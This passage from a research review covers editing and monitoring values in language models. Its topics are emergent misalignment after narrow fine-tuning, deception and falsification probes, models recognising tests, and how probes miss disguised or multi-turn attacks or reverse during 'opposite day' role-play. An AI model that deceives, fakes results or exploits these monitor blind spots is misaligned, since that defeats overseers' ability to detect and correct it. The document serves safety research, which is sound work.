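ROME changed the judgment about "confessing to a mistake" but often failed when the prompt described the same act in other words. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may spread moral reasoning more widely over their weights than factual knowledge. They also raise a simpler explanation, that ROME ties each edit to the words that name its subject. The rewordings in Meng and colleagues' test kept the subject's name, so it is fairer to compare their 96.4 per cent with Ripa and Davies' score of 0.79 for reworded verbs, although the two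 studies measured success differently.

The weakness is still serious for values. The Space Needle has one usual name, but people can describe an honest act in many ways. ROME seems to have attached a new judgment to a phrase rather than changed a concept that all these descriptions share.

All the methods appeared to leave similar actions almost untouched, but Ripa and Davies say their test of side effects was limited. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) found wider effects in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*. They edited a model's judgment or choice in one moral scenario, then measured its accuracy on many others. A single edit could raise or lower accuracy across several sets of scenarios. Judgments about justice and virtue changed most easily, while those about duties were more resistant.

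The edits were therefore too narrow in one study and spread too far in the other, perhaps because the tasks differed. Ripa and Davies replaced a common description of an act with an unusual one, whereas many of Huang, Tan and colleagues' edits reversed a verdict on whether an act was acceptable. Some of the spread could be a general shift towards one verdict rather than a change in the model's values. Neither study showed that an edited value survived further training. Both relied on what the model wrote about situations described to it, which is weak evidence of how it is disposed to act.

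### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that writes insecure code without warning the user. The trained model then gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

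In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing features from a sparse autoencoder before and after this kind of training. They found several that represented badly behaved characters, or personas. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest influence. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

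*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar changes in other models. Training on bad examples from one subject area led to misaligned answers in 16.67 to 35 per cent of cases. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became stronger, while features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. These patterns were clearest in the middle layers, although most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to alignment.

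A shared representation helps explain why the change spreads. Suppose insecure code, dangerous medical advice and cruelty all activate one feature for a harmful character. Strengthening that feature reduces the training error on every bad example. To behave badly only when writing code, the model must also learn to separate code from everything else, and the training examples don't require this. Sharing also makes it hard to correct one behaviour alone, because changing the feature affects every behaviour that depends on it.

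This fits the reasoning behind Prediction 3, that interference with a shared stage will affect many concepts instead of cleanly removing one. It fits less well with a strict distributed-only account, which predicts that training on code will affect mainly code. But it does not confirm Prediction 3, because the researchers changed what the models tended to do and did not test whether the models had begun to confuse honesty with loyalty or had lost rare value concepts first. A feature for a type of character also differs from a hub that groups concepts by meaning.

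### Compensation after an ablation

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that a later layer often compensated. This effect, called self-repair, occurred even in models trained without any parts disabled.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the compensation was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and that it sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it came from rescaling the numbers just before the model's output, which can strengthen the remaining signals even if the model has no backup copy of the lost information.

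The result resembles the mild effects of removing one anterior temporal lobe, but patients may recover over years, whereas a model compensates while processing the same text. To test whether a component matters for honesty, researchers may therefore need to ablate it together with the parts that could compensate for it, much as Schapiro and colleagues damaged both halves of their simulated hub.

### What a reliable value edit would require

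| Condition for a reliable edit | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| It changes the intended judgment. | Met for nearly all edits in GPT-2 XL with ROME and LoRA |
| It works across wordings, languages and pictures. | Partly met for wording; these editing studies did not test moral edits across languages or in pictures |
| It leaves other values and abilities intact. | Not met reliably; single edits shifted other moral judgments |
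| It changes conduct as well as stated judgments. | Not shown; the tests used sentence completions and described scenarios |
| It survives further training. | Partly met for facts; not shown for moral edits |

None of these studies met all five conditions for a single value. Knowing the precise location seems to help most with the last condition, because edits to the weights that supply a fact are harder to undo than edits that only block its use. Locating values more precisely would not solve the problem of side effects if several values depend on the same weights.

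Boglioni and colleagues suggest choosing the location in advance, by confining sensitive information to particular weights during training. This is easier for personal details than for honesty, which matters in almost everything a model writes. Developers could perhaps confine a narrow body of hazardous knowledge this way, but confining a value to one part of the model would limit the value's influence on the rest.

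## Monitoring: can value-relevant activity be read reliably in deployed models?

An edit to a model's concept of honesty has to leave everything else intact, so it works well only if that concept is separate from the rest of the model. Monitoring doesn't change the model, so it needs only a readable signal, and the neurons and directions that carry that signal can also do many other things. A value could therefore be easy to monitor even if it is impossible to edit cleanly.

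Developers need these monitors more as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Someone who reads only such a model's written reasoning could miss a decision to deceive.

### Training a probe and setting its threshold

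To train a deception probe, researchers need examples that differ in deception and as little else as possible. A common method, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses pairs of instructions. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They then feed it the same reply in both cases, such as the start of a sentence about blue whales, and record its activity at each token. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe cannot learn whether the statement is true instead.

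Logistic regression then finds the probe's weights w by gradually reducing errors on the training examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also describes a simpler method, which subtracts the average activity in the honest case from the average in the deceptive case. Han and colleagues found steering vectors for values in much the same way.

Each token gets the score w·h, and a reply's score is often the average over its tokens. The probe flags the reply if this score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more deception but also flags more honest replies, so researchers choose the threshold on a second set of examples and measure the results on a third. The third set should differ from the training examples, because people will use a deployed model in ways nobody anticipated.

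Researchers often compare probes by their AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a probe catches 95 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, and that 1 case in 10,000 is bad. A million cases then include 100 bad ones and 999,900 good ones:

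true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

A person who checked every alarm would read about 106 cases to find each real one. When bad cases are this rare, a useful probe needs a false-alarm rate far below 1 per cent, and even a probe with a high AUC may catch few bad cases at that rate.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns (single steps in an agent's work), the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that involved falsification, but at 1 per cent it caught only 18.9 per cent. False alarms also add up over a long run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2 per cent rate would give a run of 20 neutral turns a 33 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

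One remedy is to send every alarm to a second monitor that uses more compute. In the example above, suppose the second monitor also catches 95 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. If its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be true. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a case that one monitor misclassifies is more likely to be misclassified by the other.

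### Google's probes for cyberattacks

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on activity from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. When choosing thresholds, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times worse than a missed attack, and 25 times worse than a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

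The table compares three monitors: a simple probe that averages its scores over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor. All the test sets differed from the training data.

| Type of error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged legitimate security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
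| Flagged ordinary very long requests | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Missed attacks inside very long requests | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Missed attacks that built up over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The very long requests contained whole libraries of computer code, often close to a million tokens. The simple probe averaged over all the tokens, so a few harmful sentences barely changed its result. The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so one short passage can trigger it. It worked on long requests even though its training data contained only short ones.

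The signal was therefore present in the activity, and finding it depended on how the probe combined the tokens. But sensitivity to short passages can cause false alarms. Another probe, which used the peak of a running average, missed only 1.73 per cent of the attacks in long requests but flagged 13.55 per cent of ordinary long requests.

Even the selected probe would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were as rare as in the worked example. At its error rates for short requests, a million requests would yield about 91 true alarms and 7,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe alone when its score is clearly high or low, and passing uncertain cases to a language model. Passing about 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either monitor alone. In a separate comparison, a combination of the two had a lower error than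 Flash alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much. These error estimates have large uncertainty. Google has since deployed probes informed by this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

### Why deception is harder to detect

Deception probes have performed less consistently on unfamiliar data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens used. In their main comparison, they tested probes for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies.

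The standard probe, with the instructions described above, had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activity seems to contain enough information to detect most of these kinds of deception, but a probe trained on one kind often fails on another. Some of the near-perfect scores may also come from dataset quirks unrelated to deception.

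The standard probe scored highest, at 0.984, on a dataset in which the model had explicit instructions to lie, and lowest, at 0.374, on one in which the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. A score below 0.5 means that the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same dataset.

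The instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' performance, the choice among three layers 2.7 per cent, and the facts used in training 2.5 per cent. The choice of layer, at least among these later layers, therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular subject matter, and they recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception that worries a developer. In tests on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 kinds. But it was among the three best probes for only eight, so the probes also share a more general signal.

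A probe that appears to detect lying may partly be detecting the instruction to lie. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers on questions about science and history. The probe may have found a general code for lying, or it may have learned to recognize the prompt template that told the model to lie.

### Turning activity into text

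A probe detects only what it was built to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to accept activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. They used training questions with known answers, such as which words came just before the activity. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with the standard training data and proposes giving the oracle activity from several layers and tokens at once. An oracle's answer can also depend on how the question is worded.

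Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns the activity h into a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activity, producing ĥ. Training reduces the difference between the two:

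error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Anthropic explains that researchers cannot check a description directly because nobody knows what the activity encodes, so they treat a good reconstruction of the activity as a sign of a good description. In the finished tools, the second copy recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activity from the descriptions.

Even when reconstruction is good, a description may not mean what it appears to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

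Descriptions still contain false claims at a substantial rate, and longer training did not reduce it. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that did not appear in the text. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true than isolated ones. These checks cover only claims about the text, which a reader can verify. Monitoring values depends on claims about what the model has concluded or intends, which are harder to check.

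The researchers tested such claims indirectly by looking for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized when it was in a safety or ability test. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated a test. This flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten sets, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested also changed the results in the expected direction. But in a blackmail test, the tool found less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response.

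According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools are more useful for suggesting what to investigate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI investigator the text they produced, it could find the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour without access to the training data.

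### Recognizing deception or intending it

A monitor for honesty should detect a disposition to deceive, but a probe may detect only that deception is relevant to the text. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified the Boeing answer correctly.

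The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* read GLM-4.7-Flash's activity as the model processed transcripts of Gemini's work. GLM had not falsified anything, so the probe must have detected GLM's representation of falsification in the transcript, or something correlated with it. Such a probe can help an auditor, but it comes closer to reading a value concept than a value disposition.

Descriptions of activity can cause the same confusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception when the model gave its answer but not before, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

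Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They compare other misleading behaviour to a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. The dog misleads its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A model that lies while playing a deceptive character may just be following instructions. If researchers label such behaviour as deception, a probe can score well without detecting the strategic kind that worries them.

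Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the model believes about its audience and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. This would give better labels but takes careful work on each case. Another option is to look for statements that the model represents as false, whatever its reasons for making them. Google's cyberattack probes largely avoid the problem because they target harmful requests rather than harmful intentions. They only require the model to recognize harm, which it can do even when it doesn't refuse.

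### Reading information the model does not use

A probe can also detect information that has little effect on what the model does. For example, Han and colleagues found that the best direction for reading a value was not the best one for steering the model towards it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions captured information that influenced the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they changed references to rabbits in the description to mice, then used the second copy to convert the edit into a steering direction. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

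In another test, the model's instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering the model to match at a single token, made odd answers much more common. Steering in random directions had a weaker effect. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so this is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The failures with the couplet are harder to interpret because the model may use the same information at other layers or tokens.

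A probe can be a useful monitor without reading a cause of the behaviour, as long as its signal and the behaviour continue to occur together. A smoke alarm is useful in this way, even though smoke does not start fires. The risk is that the signal and the behaviour stop occurring together on new inputs. In one case, readings along a harm direction depended largely on the punctuation at the end of an instruction.

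Some tools therefore consider a component's effects. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons for both what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and improve the Jacobian lens, which reads concepts from a layer using the average effect of small changes in the layer's activity. But an average over many texts does not show that the model used a concept in a particular reply.

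### When the code changes

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation continues. They trained a classifier on activity from Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then measured

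margin = sum over questions of (score of correct answer − score of wrong answer)

The margin was positive at the start but became negative after a user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. A monitor that relied on either direction would then have rated wrong answers as factual, or unethical ones as ethical.

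Because the classifier might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was true, the researchers added "opposite day" examples to its training. The new direction remained fairly stable for general science questions, even during long role-plays about whether the model was conscious or divine. It still reversed for questions about the topic of the role-play, such as whether the model had subjective experiences. The reversal appeared in most of the layers where the classifier worked at all, so reading a different layer would not have solved the problem. Codes in the human hub also change, but they do so within a second of a person seeing a picture.

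The model may have come to treat the false statements as true within its role. If so, the probe read the model's current representation correctly, and the statements were not lies in Smith and colleagues' sense. Even then, a high factuality score would not show that a statement was true.

These conversations were deliberately unusual, and the effect was much weaker when the model read a story clearly presented as science fiction. They show that a reversal can happen but do not show that it is common. More varied training data may help, as Kramár and colleagues found for cyberattacks, but developers cannot test a probe on every conversation a model might have.

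The evidence on retraining is more encouraging, though less direct. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed how the models classified those requests internally. But *Circuit-Diff* found that repeated edits made an interpretability tool much less accurate. None of these studies tested the same probe on several versions of a deployed model. However, developers can retest a probe before each release and retrain it with little compute if its accuracy has fallen.
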